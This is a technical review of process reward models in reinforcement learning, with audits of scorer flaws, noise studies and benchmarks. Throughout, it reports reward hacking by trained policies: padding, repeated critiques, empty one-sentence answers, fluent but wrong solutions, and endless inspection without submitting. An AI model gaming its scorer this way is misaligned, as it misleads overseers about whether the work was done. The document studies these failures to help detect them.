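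The imaginary program-repair agent that checks its work ten times and never submits fails in the same way. The scoring rules may explain why a real agent would drift towards this. Looking at the footage again can yield new information and earn +1, while the message submitting the work is at most an honest status report, which earns 0. The rules penalised repetition only if the agent issued the same command on three consecutive turns and got the same output each time, so an agent that inspected a slightly different frame every turn would avoid the penalty.

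Much of what the process reward taught was sensible. Before training, the agent looked at no images in 7.4% of its attempts, and under the fixed weight this fell to 0.3%. It also reasoned at greater length and more often used words of self-correction, such as "wait" or "reconsider". Longer reasoning and self-correction can't identify the failure by themselves, because the policy with the best overall score showed even more of both but, unlike this agent, usually finished its attempts.

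### Why the longest job gained

Fine Cut is the exception in the table, because even the fixed weight beat outcomes alone there, by 0.239 to 0.201. Zhao and colleagues suggest that credit assignment may explain this. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so the model learns least from it when good and bad turns are thoroughly mixed. On Fine Cut, the process scorer rated 17% of the untrained model's turns positive and 36% negative, compared with 43% to 55% positive and 9% to 12% negative on the other three jobs.

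The turn counts suggest a second reason: a process reward that encourages long work does less harm on a job that needs long work. Before training, the agent averaged 87 turns on Fine Cut tasks and between 15 and 22 on the other three jobs. Under the fixed weight, it took between 70 and 85 turns on all four. The other jobs therefore took more than three times as many turns as before, while Fine Cut took no more.

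Fine Cut warrants some caution because it is also the only job whose outcome score depends entirely on a language model's judgement. The process and outcome judges were different models, but both came from Google's Gemini family and may give high scores to similar work.

The team then tried to keep the early benefits of the process reward and avoid the later damage. They took the fixed-weight policy as it stood after update 20 and continued its training with a falling weight. For update u between 20 and 30, the weight was

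λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

and from update 30 onwards it was zero. The cube makes the weight fall quickly at first, so that by update 25 it was already down to 0.0625. From then on the outcome reward did nearly all the work.

This policy scored 0.447 overall, the best result in the study, and only 6.2% of its attempts hit a limit. It still looked almost as often as the fixed-weight policy, with 130 images per attempt compared with 144, while the policy trained on outcomes alone averaged 84. Because the two process-reward runs were identical up to update 20, the damage must have come from training after that point.

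Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over outcomes alone came from Fine Cut. Across the other three jobs, the average scores were almost the same, at 0.568 with the method and 0.559 with outcomes alone. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the team chose when to lower the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. The evidence for the method is therefore weaker than the evidence for the failure, since a truncation rate of 44% is hard to attribute to chance but a lead of 0.034 might not appear in a second run.

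Two further runs suggest that detailed feedback is not enough by itself. Both used on-policy self-distillation, which trains the policy without a reward. The policy learns to match, word by word, the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model that is given extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the policy ended at 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's 0.284. When the copy was given a suggestion from Gemini 3.8 Flash for each turn, the policy's score fell to 0.044. That policy quit after about 12 turns, and in 35% of attempts it never looked at an image. The researchers could not establish the cause. The comparison with the other runs is also uneven, because self-distillation used one attempt per task and the reward-based methods used eight.

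### Fluent errors and empty steps

The film-editing runs that used a process reward also used an outcome reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. The training problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers ran the experiment with two PRMs, and the policy learned a different trick for each.

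The first, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates after every step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate is the solution's score. During training this score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate, fluent solutions with faulty reasoning.

The second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to detect the first wrong step, so a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps. Within 100 training steps, the policy had a perfect score of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stopped. Stopping there was safest because the sentence contains no errors and adding to it could only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

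The policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, so the Skywork run is better evidence of reward without improvement than of decline. A stronger policy might have had more room to decline, or might have learned something useful. A weak policy is also unusually vulnerable to a bad process scorer. At a 3% success rate, about 78% of groups of eight contain no success, so adding an outcome reward would have changed nothing in those groups.

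Tiwari and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the Skywork score came from wording. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, which it had not trained on, and had them rephrased so that the mathematics stayed the same. If the score reflected the reasoning, rephrasing should have made little difference. The average fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on the same problems, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

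(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The researchers attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. The "content" label could mislead, because rephrasing changes vocabulary and syntax but keeps the order of the steps and the claims in them, including the false ones. Accuracy on the training problems was close to zero, so the 57% probably reflects little improvement in the mathematics. The test is still useful because it needs no correct answers. A developer can run it on any set of written solutions to see how much the score depends on wording.

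Rephrasing changes the scores of ordinary solutions much less. In separate tests, the team altered existing solutions, or the questions they answered, and measured the average change in score. These tests used the same Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork model with 7 billion parameters.

| Change | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
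| False assumption added to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |

A good scorer should barely react to the first change and mark the next three down heavily. For example, a solution that begins with a three-mile walk to work is wrong once the question says eight miles. Skywork often failed to penalise such errors. Qwen's averages look better, but when solutions contained false assumptions, it cut some scores by a full point and hardly changed many others.

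For swapped questions, the paper's text conflicts with its averages. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but the average drops more for Qwen. This result is best left out of any comparison between the two.

The Qwen PRM was much better than the other scorer at detecting changed numbers and false assumptions, but the policy trained on it ended up writing nothing of value. None of these alterations tested how the scorer would treat a solution with no mathematics in it. The last row perhaps hinted at the problem, since removing the question altogether lowered a solution's score by only 0.07. A scorer can detect errors without checking whether the solution makes progress on the problem. Deliberate attacks on the scorers also greatly raised the scores of wrong solutions for the smallest model, but had little effect on the two larger ones.

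### Padding and repetition

A process reward seems sounder when the scorer compares a model's work with a human example instead of judging its quality unaided. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba tried this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using models that judge other models' answers. Each model reads two answers to the same question, writes critiques of them, and picks the better one. Its outcome reward depends on whether its pick matches the human verdict.

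A guess between two choices is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique behind it is sound. In the team's tests, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those made by one specialised model with 7 billion parameters. The team therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same points as a human critic.

The first version of the reward measured recall, which is the share of the human critic's points that also appear in the model's critique. Extra points can't lower recall, and each one has some chance of matching, so the policy learned to produce far too many critiques. The training reward rose while performance on benchmarks got worse.

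The team switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's own points that match a human one). This should have penalised padding. In long training runs, however, the policy began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and the process score rose while the outcome reward declined.

A small example shows how repetition could raise the reward. Suppose the human critic made two points, and the model makes one that matches and one that doesn't. Recall, precision and F1 are all 0.5. The process reward required an F1 above 0.5, so this critique earns nothing. Now suppose the model states its matching point five times, and the scorer counts every statement separately. Five of its six points match, which raises precision to 0.83 and F1 to 0.63, so the critique earns the reward without adding any new information.

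To remedy this, the team changed the scorer's instructions so that it first checked whether the model had repeated the same argument. They give no figures for either episode, so readers cannot tell how far performance fell or how completely the new instruction fixed the problem.

The researchers had already taken the sensible precaution of giving the process reward only when the model chose the better answer, but the policy still learned to repeat itself. A likely reason is that, among attempts with the right choice, the repetitive ones still received more reward. The precaution removed the reward for good critiques attached to wrong choices, but it didn't make the scorer harder to game.

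With these repairs, the process reward improved the 7-billion-parameter model's results on all seven benchmarks in the main comparison. Average accuracy was 0.634, compared with 0.616 for the same training without the process reward. (The paper prints the first average as 0.648, but the seven scores it lists average 0.634.) The team found the gaming during development because they were also watching response length and the outcome reward.

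Padding also appeared in film editing, where Zhao and colleagues report that the fixed-weight policy made more and more redundant tool calls as training went on. By the end, it made about three times as many calls per attempt as the policy trained on outcomes alone.

### Failures that leave fewer traces

Length is no help if the agent chases the score without doing more work. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, tested this with agents that build predictive models from tables of data. The agent plans its work, inspects the data, writes code and submits a model, which the evaluator runs once on hidden test data. Before any penalties, the reward for the agent's steps is

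reward = 0.55 × predictive performance + 0.15 × quality of plan + 0.30 × quality of code

so more than half of it depends on measured performance, and the rest comes from automatic checks on how the agent works.

In this study, the researchers told the agents to maximise the reward instead of training them to do so. One version of the instruction named the criteria, and the other didn't reveal them. The researchers ran 480 attempts under each version, using eight models and ten tasks. On the quality scale, 0 is a trivial solution and 1 is a reference solution.

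| Instruction | Final reward | Quality on hidden test | Model calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.600 | 0.754 | 7.6 |
| Maximise reward, criteria hidden | 0.603 | 0.704 | 7.1 |
| Maximise reward, criteria named | 0.614 | 0.715 | 7.2 |

The reward barely changed, but quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039. The agents also made slightly fewer calls and wrote less text than usual, so a search for padding would have missed the drop.

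A harsher instruction told the agents to treat the reward as their only goal and deliberately leave the task unsolved. In 120 matched attempts, this lowered the reward from 0.630 to 0.603 and quality from 0.747 to 0.664. None of those agents tampered with data or broke into the evaluator's files. The instruction did not help the agents gain reward overall, probably because a large share of the reward depends on performance. Even so, in 10 of 40 combinations of model and task, the agents gained some reward that the checks failed to catch.

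An instruction in a prompt puts much less pressure on an agent than thousands of scored attempts do, so these figures don't indicate how large the gap could become in training. They do show that an agent's work can get worse when it pursues a score, even if its parameters don't change.

Tsymbalov and colleagues also found that the correlation between reward and quality depends on whether one compares attempts within a task or across tasks. In nine of the ten tasks, attempts with a higher reward tended to do better on the hidden test. When the researchers pooled all attempts, the correlation became slightly negative, because tasks differ in how easily they yield reward and how easily an agent can solve them. A developer who mixes easy and hard tasks in one graph could see a conflict between reward and quality that does not exist, or miss one that does.

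During training, the clearest sign of this failure is a process score that keeps rising after the success rate has peaked. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports this for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model playing ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet using at most 30 commands.

Choudhury's AgentPRM trains a process reward model (PRM) on the agent's own results. The agent plays thousands of games, and each action gets a value based on how often the games that included it ended in success. The PRM learns to predict these values, and the policy then trains to raise the PRM's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version. The new policy plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

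Over three cycles, success on a test set of unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then to 85.8% and 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the PRM also chose among 16 candidate actions on each turn. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 65.7% with the same prompt.

The failure appeared when a policy trained for too long on one PRM. In a run where the PRM was trained on 10,000 games, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the PRM's score on validation tasks kept rising. Validating on new tasks did not reveal the problem because the same PRM scored them, and it had been trained on games from an earlier policy that behaved differently.

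Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data. Disagreement between them might have exposed the problem, but all their scores rose together. The PRMs probably had the same blind spots because their data came from the same source. The study left open how to detect the decline reliably without measuring success.

Success can also drop for reasons other than reward hacking. In another of Choudhury's runs, it fell from 64% to 32% and then recovered without any intervention. Choudhury attributes the fall to noise in a PRM trained on too few games. A single bad measurement would have looked the same in both runs, so you need several measurements over a stretch of training to tell a lasting decline from a temporary one.

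### Signs to look for

Each sign in this table can have an innocent cause, so it is a reason to check the verified outcome and not a diagnosis.

| Sign | Documented example | What to track | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Critics that made far too many points; film editors that made three times as many tool calls | Points or tool calls per attempt, compared with the outcome-only baseline | The tasks have become harder |
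| Repetition | The same critique stated again and again | Share of duplicate statements or commands | A retry after a temporary fault |
| Empty steps | One opening sentence in place of a solution | Share of attempts with no checkable claim or action; sudden falls in length | The task needs only a short answer |
| Fluent error | Elaborate mathematics with a score above 0.8 and accuracy of at most 4% | Accuracy, and the change in score after rephrasing | The problems are beyond the policy's ability |
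| Failure to finish | 44.1% of film-editing attempts cut off by a limit | Share of attempts that reach a limit, for each type of task | The limit is too low for the task |

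## Testing the process scorer before training on it

The policy that ended up writing a single opening sentence received a perfect process score for it. The developers could have found this weakness before training by giving that sentence to the scorer. An audit does this systematically, without a policy or a training run, by comparing the scorer's ratings of a prepared set of attempts with their true quality.

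### Selection error and the signed gap

To run the audit, a developer chooses some tasks and prepares several attempts at each, from excellent to useless. A simple way to make the weaker attempts is to spoil copies of a sound one by leaving out steps, adding irrelevant ones, reversing the conclusion or keeping only the opening. The developer can also add rephrased solutions and changed questions, which Tiwari and colleagues used. Someone who knows the right solution gives each attempt a true value between 0 and 1, and the process scorer then rates the same attempts.

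The table shows four attempts at one task. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages each set of values would produce if the four attempts formed a group.

| Attempt | True value | Scorer's value | Difference | Advantage from true values | Advantage from scorer's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +1.26 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.48 | +0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.29 | +0.70 |
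| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −1.45 | −1.71 |

Four attempts make six pairs. The scorer wrongly ranks both B and C above A, which counts as two mistakes, and it ties B with C, which counts as half a mistake. It correctly ranks D below the other three. The selection error is therefore 2.5/6, or about 0.42, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The calculation would exclude any pair with equal true values.

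The signed gap is the average difference between the scorer's value and the true value:

(−0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = +0.15

The gap is positive, so this scorer is optimistic.

Attempt C shows why ranking matters in training. It is worse than the group average, so training on true values would discourage it, but training on the scorer's values reinforces it more strongly than A, the best of the four. The signed gap does no harm by itself. If the scorer rated every attempt 0.15 lower, the gap would vanish but the advantages would stay the same, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The gap can help show whether the ranking errors come from overrating poor work or underrating good work. An average can hide this, so it is also worth calculating the gap for each kind of attempt.

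### An experiment with exact true values

For most tasks, people can only estimate the true values. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate them. They audited seven kinds of flawed scorer, trained a model on each, and measured the true quality of every rollout during training.

The task is to explain why an automated gate allowed or blocked an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each gate is an ordered list of authorisation rules, and the first rule that matches the request determines the decision. A request has ten features, such as the user's role, the level of authentication and the destination of the data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The decision is treated as the outcome and the reasons given for it as the process, although the scorers rate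 each explanation as a whole, not sentence by sentence.

A set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever the others are, and no smaller part of the set would do. The exact process reward is

2PR / (P + R) − penalties

where P, the precision, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. R, the recall, is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation cites. The penalties are for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

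Suppose a gate blocks a request only because the user is not authenticated and the data would go to a public website. An explanation that cites those two features scores 1. If it cites all ten features, precision falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.33. If it cites only the missing authentication, recall falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.67. A scorer that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient reverses the ranking of the last two, giving full marks to the explanation with ten features and less to the one with a single feature.

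The researchers taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the task from examples, then trained it for 150 steps on each scorer, with eight rollouts per step. The test set was 96 requests to four gates that the model had not trained on. True quality was 0.731 at the start. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871.

| Process scorer | Difference from the exact reward | Selection error | Signed gap | True quality after training |
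|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or not cited with a probability of 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, at 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
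| Noise, 30% | The same, at 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Treats certain related features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

(Two values in the last column come from two runs.)

### Padding, starvation, dilution and no harm

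Training on the sufficiency scorer led the model to pad its explanations. By the end, the scorer's average rating on the test set was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The scorer rated it 1.00, but its true quality was 0.55. A model can get full marks from this scorer by citing almost every feature, without working out which ones matter. The recall-only scorer had the same weakness and led to the same behaviour.

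A length check would have missed this padding because the explanations became shorter, from 65 to 57 words in the first run. A developer has to count what the scorer fails to penalise, which here is irrelevant features.

The outcome-only scorer caused starvation, where training stops because the scores don't differ. Nearly every explanation named the right decision and received the maximum score, so all the advantages in a group were zero in 137 of the 150 steps. True quality ended at 0.714, about where it started, although a perfect average score would have looked like a success.

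With the noisy scorers, every step produced an update, but random errors diluted the signal. True quality fell as much with 30% noise as it did in the padding runs. However, the noisy scorers rated the trained model's work below its true value, so a developer would have seen a disappointing score and looked for the cause, whereas the padding runs appeared to be going very well.

Outdated rules, coarse categories and the language-model judge did little or no harm, because they ranked explanations almost correctly. On one gate, deleting the most influential rule changed the decision for 10% of all possible requests, but the selection error was only 0.042. However, one of the two runs with coarse categories lost slightly more quality than the researchers' limit for "harmless" allowed.

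Arunkumar and colleagues had expected the model to game the judge. At the start of training, the judge's average score was 0.884 and true quality was 0.731, which suggested that the judge scored too high. On the audit's prepared attempts, it scored slightly too low and its selection error was low, and the audit turned out to be the better guide to what happened in training. The disagreement shows a weakness of the signed gap, whose sign can depend on which attempts go into the audit. This run does not show that language-model judges are safe in general. The judge only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a formula turned them into a score, whereas a judge that gives an overall grade can be wrong in many more ways.

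### From the audit to the damage

The researchers summarised their runs in one relation:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Damage is the average true quality reached with the exact reward, 0.871, minus the true quality reached with the flawed scorer. The selection error is s, and u is the share of training steps in which the rollouts received different scores, so that the model could learn something. A short pilot run is enough to estimate u. The constant β is the damage per unit of s · u. Its fitted value was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

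For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547. The relation gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. About two-thirds of that damage was missed improvement that the exact reward would have produced, and the remaining 0.064 was a decline from the starting point. For the outcome-only scorer, the relation gives 0.071, less than half of the actual 0.158.

An optimistic scorer probably does more damage per mistake than a pessimistic one, because the policy can learn to produce the bad work it rewards. A pessimistic scorer gives good work too little reward, which wastes part of the signal but doesn't train the policy towards any particular bad habit.

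The constants came from 13 runs that had already finished, so a close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore rewrote the training program with different software, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, and found the same main patterns. The sufficiency scorer did damage in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. Outdated rules and coarse categories were again harmless. Optimistic scorers still did more damage per unit of s · u than pessimistic ones, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally, though the new factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

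The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency scorer caused damage of between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The relation also predicted the damage very poorly. In the first new set of runs, it predicted 0.311 from the sufficiency scorer and 0.389 from the outcome-only scorer, but the actual figures were 0.084 and 0.033. The researchers tested and ruled out three technical explanations: the number of parameters trained, the precision of the model's weights and the precision of the trained parameters.

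The model's starting ability did matter in one case. Phi lost 0.017 when it started out weak, which could easily be chance, but 0.087 after more initial training. A pilot with a weak model may therefore make a scorer look safer than it is.

So the two audit figures can help a developer choose between scorers and decide what to watch for, but they can't predict how much quality a run will lose. The evidence for even those uses is narrow. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, and all the informative training runs used one kind of task. In the original set, the outcome-only, recall-only and judge setups and two of the three noise levels had only one run each. The measure of true quality relied on a program that detects which features an explanation mentions, and a language model rather than people checked that program.

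The team also tried 14 sets of real, public authorisation rules. The audit gave similar results, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only scorer and 0.165 for the sufficiency scorer, which was again optimistic. Training on these rules revealed little because the task was too easy. But when the researchers tested the padding model from the earlier runs on five of the sets, it had the highest combined score for precision and recall of any version, 0.779, despite having nearly the lowest precision. Here even the combined score hid the padding, so it is safer to report precision and recall separately.

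### How much noise can training tolerate?

The damage from noise in those runs seems to conflict with the results of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. When they deliberately reversed every test result in a random 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with clean rewards. At 30%, it was about two points lower. They used only 90 test problems, and the uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they do not claim a general threshold.

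*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reported much less reassuring results. The models were trained on sums of decimal numbers, where clean rewards raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 90%. Random errors in the rewards mostly slowed learning. But when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began with that word and worked through the sum as usual, so accuracy improved before levelling off too low.

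The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. When one checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off. When it was restricted to accepting such answers on only one side, either too high or too low, it made fewer errors, but the models ended up worse.

Both experiments tested checks on final answers, but the calculation that explains them applies to process scores too. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns its advantages A into −A. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is

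(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

With p = 0.2, the average update keeps 60% of its strength and its direction doesn't change. This calculation ignores the training algorithm's limit on update size. A checker that always accepts "python" makes the same mistake each time, so its errors add up.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose that ranking errors explain the dispute, and these errors do explain a lot of it. A scorer can get most of its values wrong and still be harmless if it gets the order right. But selection error counts random and systematic mistakes alike. Reversing 20% of groups produces a selection error of 0.20, nearly the same as the sufficiency scorer's 0.209, yet the sufficiency scorer did far more harm.

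There are two ways to look for systematic mistakes before training. If the scorer gives varying results, as a language-model judge often does, a developer can rate each attempt many times and recalculate the selection error from the averages. Random mistakes mostly disappear, and consistent ones remain. For a suspicious behaviour t, a developer can also use what Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage:

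C(t) = average true advantage of the attempts that show t

This test uses attempts by the starting policy and a trusted measure of quality. In experiments, wrongly rewarding a common behaviour led to collapse when its C(t) was negative and to a plateau when its C(t) was positive. Rare behaviours with a negative C(t) tended to die out. The padding runs fit this pattern. The starting model already cited five or six features in a typical explanation, while models trained on the exact reward ended up at about four, so excessive citation was common and harmful from the beginning.

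Noise figures from different studies are also hard to compare, because the effect of a given noise rate depends on what the noise is applied to. Plesner and colleagues found that 10% noise barely changed the final score when it reversed whole groups (0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean rewards). The score fell to 0.863 when the noise reversed single programs, and to 0.852 when it reversed single test results. In the study of authorisation gates, a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features means that about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰) contain at least one misread feature.

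The training method matters as well. The same 15% noise lowered true quality by 0.02 or less in the rewritten program, but reduced it to 0.083 in an early version of the original program, which had smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a Qwen model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% for clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the apparent tolerance for noise may be partly specific to Qwen models.

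When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test results with a language model's predictions, the outcome depended heavily on which model they used. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but the decline looks much more like the effect of consistent errors, such as those of the "python" checker, than of random noise.

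### What step-error benchmarks measure

Many developers rely on published benchmarks instead of building their own audit. The best known is *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 written solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad level. For each solution, the scorer must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

The main result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A scorer that locates the first error in 32.4% of flawed solutions and passes 91.7% of correct ones gets

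2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9

The harmonic mean stops a scorer from doing well by approving everything. However, it is the same when the two accuracies are swapped, so an optimistic scorer and a harsh one can get the same score.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares PRMs with general language models on this benchmark and on a new one of 3,595 solutions in science and logic. The general models in the table could reason before answering.

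| Process scorer | Type | ProcessBench F1 | Science and logic F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General model | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General model | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 26.5 |

The highest ProcessBench score in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is 87.9, for OpenAI's older o1-mini. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. The drop outside mathematics is likely to matter more to most developers, since the PRMs lost over half their score there. In science and logic, the four best PRMs overlooked the first error in 53% of flawed solutions, compared with 27% for the four best general models. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem and marked a sound step as wrong before the real error in 42% of flawed solutions.

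Locating errors in agents' work is also hard. On a benchmark of agent failures, the larger version of GPRM found the earliest faulty step in 54% of cases, and a method based on GPT-4.1 found it in 45%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason is that an agent can fail by omitting an action, collecting too little evidence or exploring aimlessly, in which case there may be no single wrong step to find.

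A poor benchmark result is a good reason to reject a scorer, but a good result doesn't show that the scorer will stay reliable during training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, yet it gave full marks to a single opening sentence. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leads the table, was the process scorer in the film-editing runs where 44% of attempts hit a limit.

Both policies raised their scores with steps that contained no errors but didn't complete the task, so better error detection would not have solved either problem.

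Another benchmark, PRMBench, tests for this problem more directly because it includes a category for redundant steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 49.0 on redundancy, 71.0 on the soundness of steps, and 65.5 overall. A developer worried about padding would learn more from the redundancy score than from the overall score.

Benchmarks also use a fixed set of solutions, while a policy's work changes as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They also cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the trained model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Accuracy is therefore a rough guide, but in another case a checker that was much more accurate than its rival on fixed answers improved the trained model by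 only 0.8 points. The survey recommends measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training. For a process scorer, this means repeating the audit with fresh rollouts, including the highest-scoring ones.

### How the labels shape a PRM

A PRM learns from labeled steps, so errors in the labels can become errors in the scores. People can write the labels, but this is expensive and not fully reliable. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, the collection of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues made at OpenAI.

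A cheaper method is to sample continuations. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. The label for the step is the share of these continuations that reach the correct final answer. Nobody has to read the step, but the label doesn't directly measure whether the step is correct.

Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each of two steps. One step contains a slip in an easy problem, and the model recovers in six of the continuations, so the label is 0.75. The other step is a correct move in a hard problem that the model can rarely finish, and only one continuation succeeds, so the label is 0.125. If the developer counts steps with labels above 0.5 as correct, both steps are misclassified. A stronger model would recover from more slips, which would raise the labels of wrong steps further.

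*ProcessBench* reports that, among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained at least one error for grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition-style problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the two olympiad-level sets. Labels based on reaching the correct answer are therefore likely to be most misleading on hard problems, where training depends most on the process score.

Math-Shepherd, an early PRM trained on sampled continuations, shows the expected pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that it located the first error in 32% of flawed solutions to the easiest problems and 14% of those to the hardest, while passing 92% and 73% of the correct solutions. A Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K located the first error in 53% and 30% of the flawed solutions. The two PRMs also differ in other ways, so the training labels may explain only part of this gap.

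Developers have tried to fix the method. The PRMs in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) learned from both sampled continuations and a language-model judge's verdicts, a combination that helps reduce label noise, according to *R-PRM* (2025). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces continuations with a measure of how far a step moves the model towards the correct answer. This measure gave better ProcessBench results than continuations did, but like continuations, it measures progress towards an answer rather than whether the step is valid.

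Labeling agents' actions involves a further choice, because a step can be reasonable in itself and still build on an earlier mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares carrying the earlier error forward with judging each step independently. The researchers had language models rate the steps, then used the ratings to choose the best of eight attempts. With a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons before answering, carrying errors forward raised accuracy from 50.9% to 64.2%. With the ordinary version, it lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 49.1%.

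Eventual success can be a good target for a PRM to estimate, and Choudhury's household agent improved a great deal by training on such estimates. The audit should use the same definition as the scorer. If the PRM estimates the chance of success, the true values should be measured success rates from each step. If it judges correctness, they should come from people or programs that check the step itself. Otherwise, the audit could show a high selection error for an accurate scorer, or pass a scorer that approves wrong but recoverable steps.

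## Comparing the process reward with training on outcomes alone

To find out whether a process reward improves a policy, a developer has to compare the policy's verified outcomes with those of a baseline trained on outcomes alone. An audit can reject a bad process scorer, but it can't show that training with a good one will beat that baseline.

Suppose the policy trained with the process reward scores three points higher than the one trained on outcomes alone. It may have learned from the process reward which steps help. But the extra reward may instead have made the updates larger or caused updates in groups whose outcome rewards were identical, or the run may have been lucky. Comparing four training runs that differ only in their reward can separate most of these explanations.

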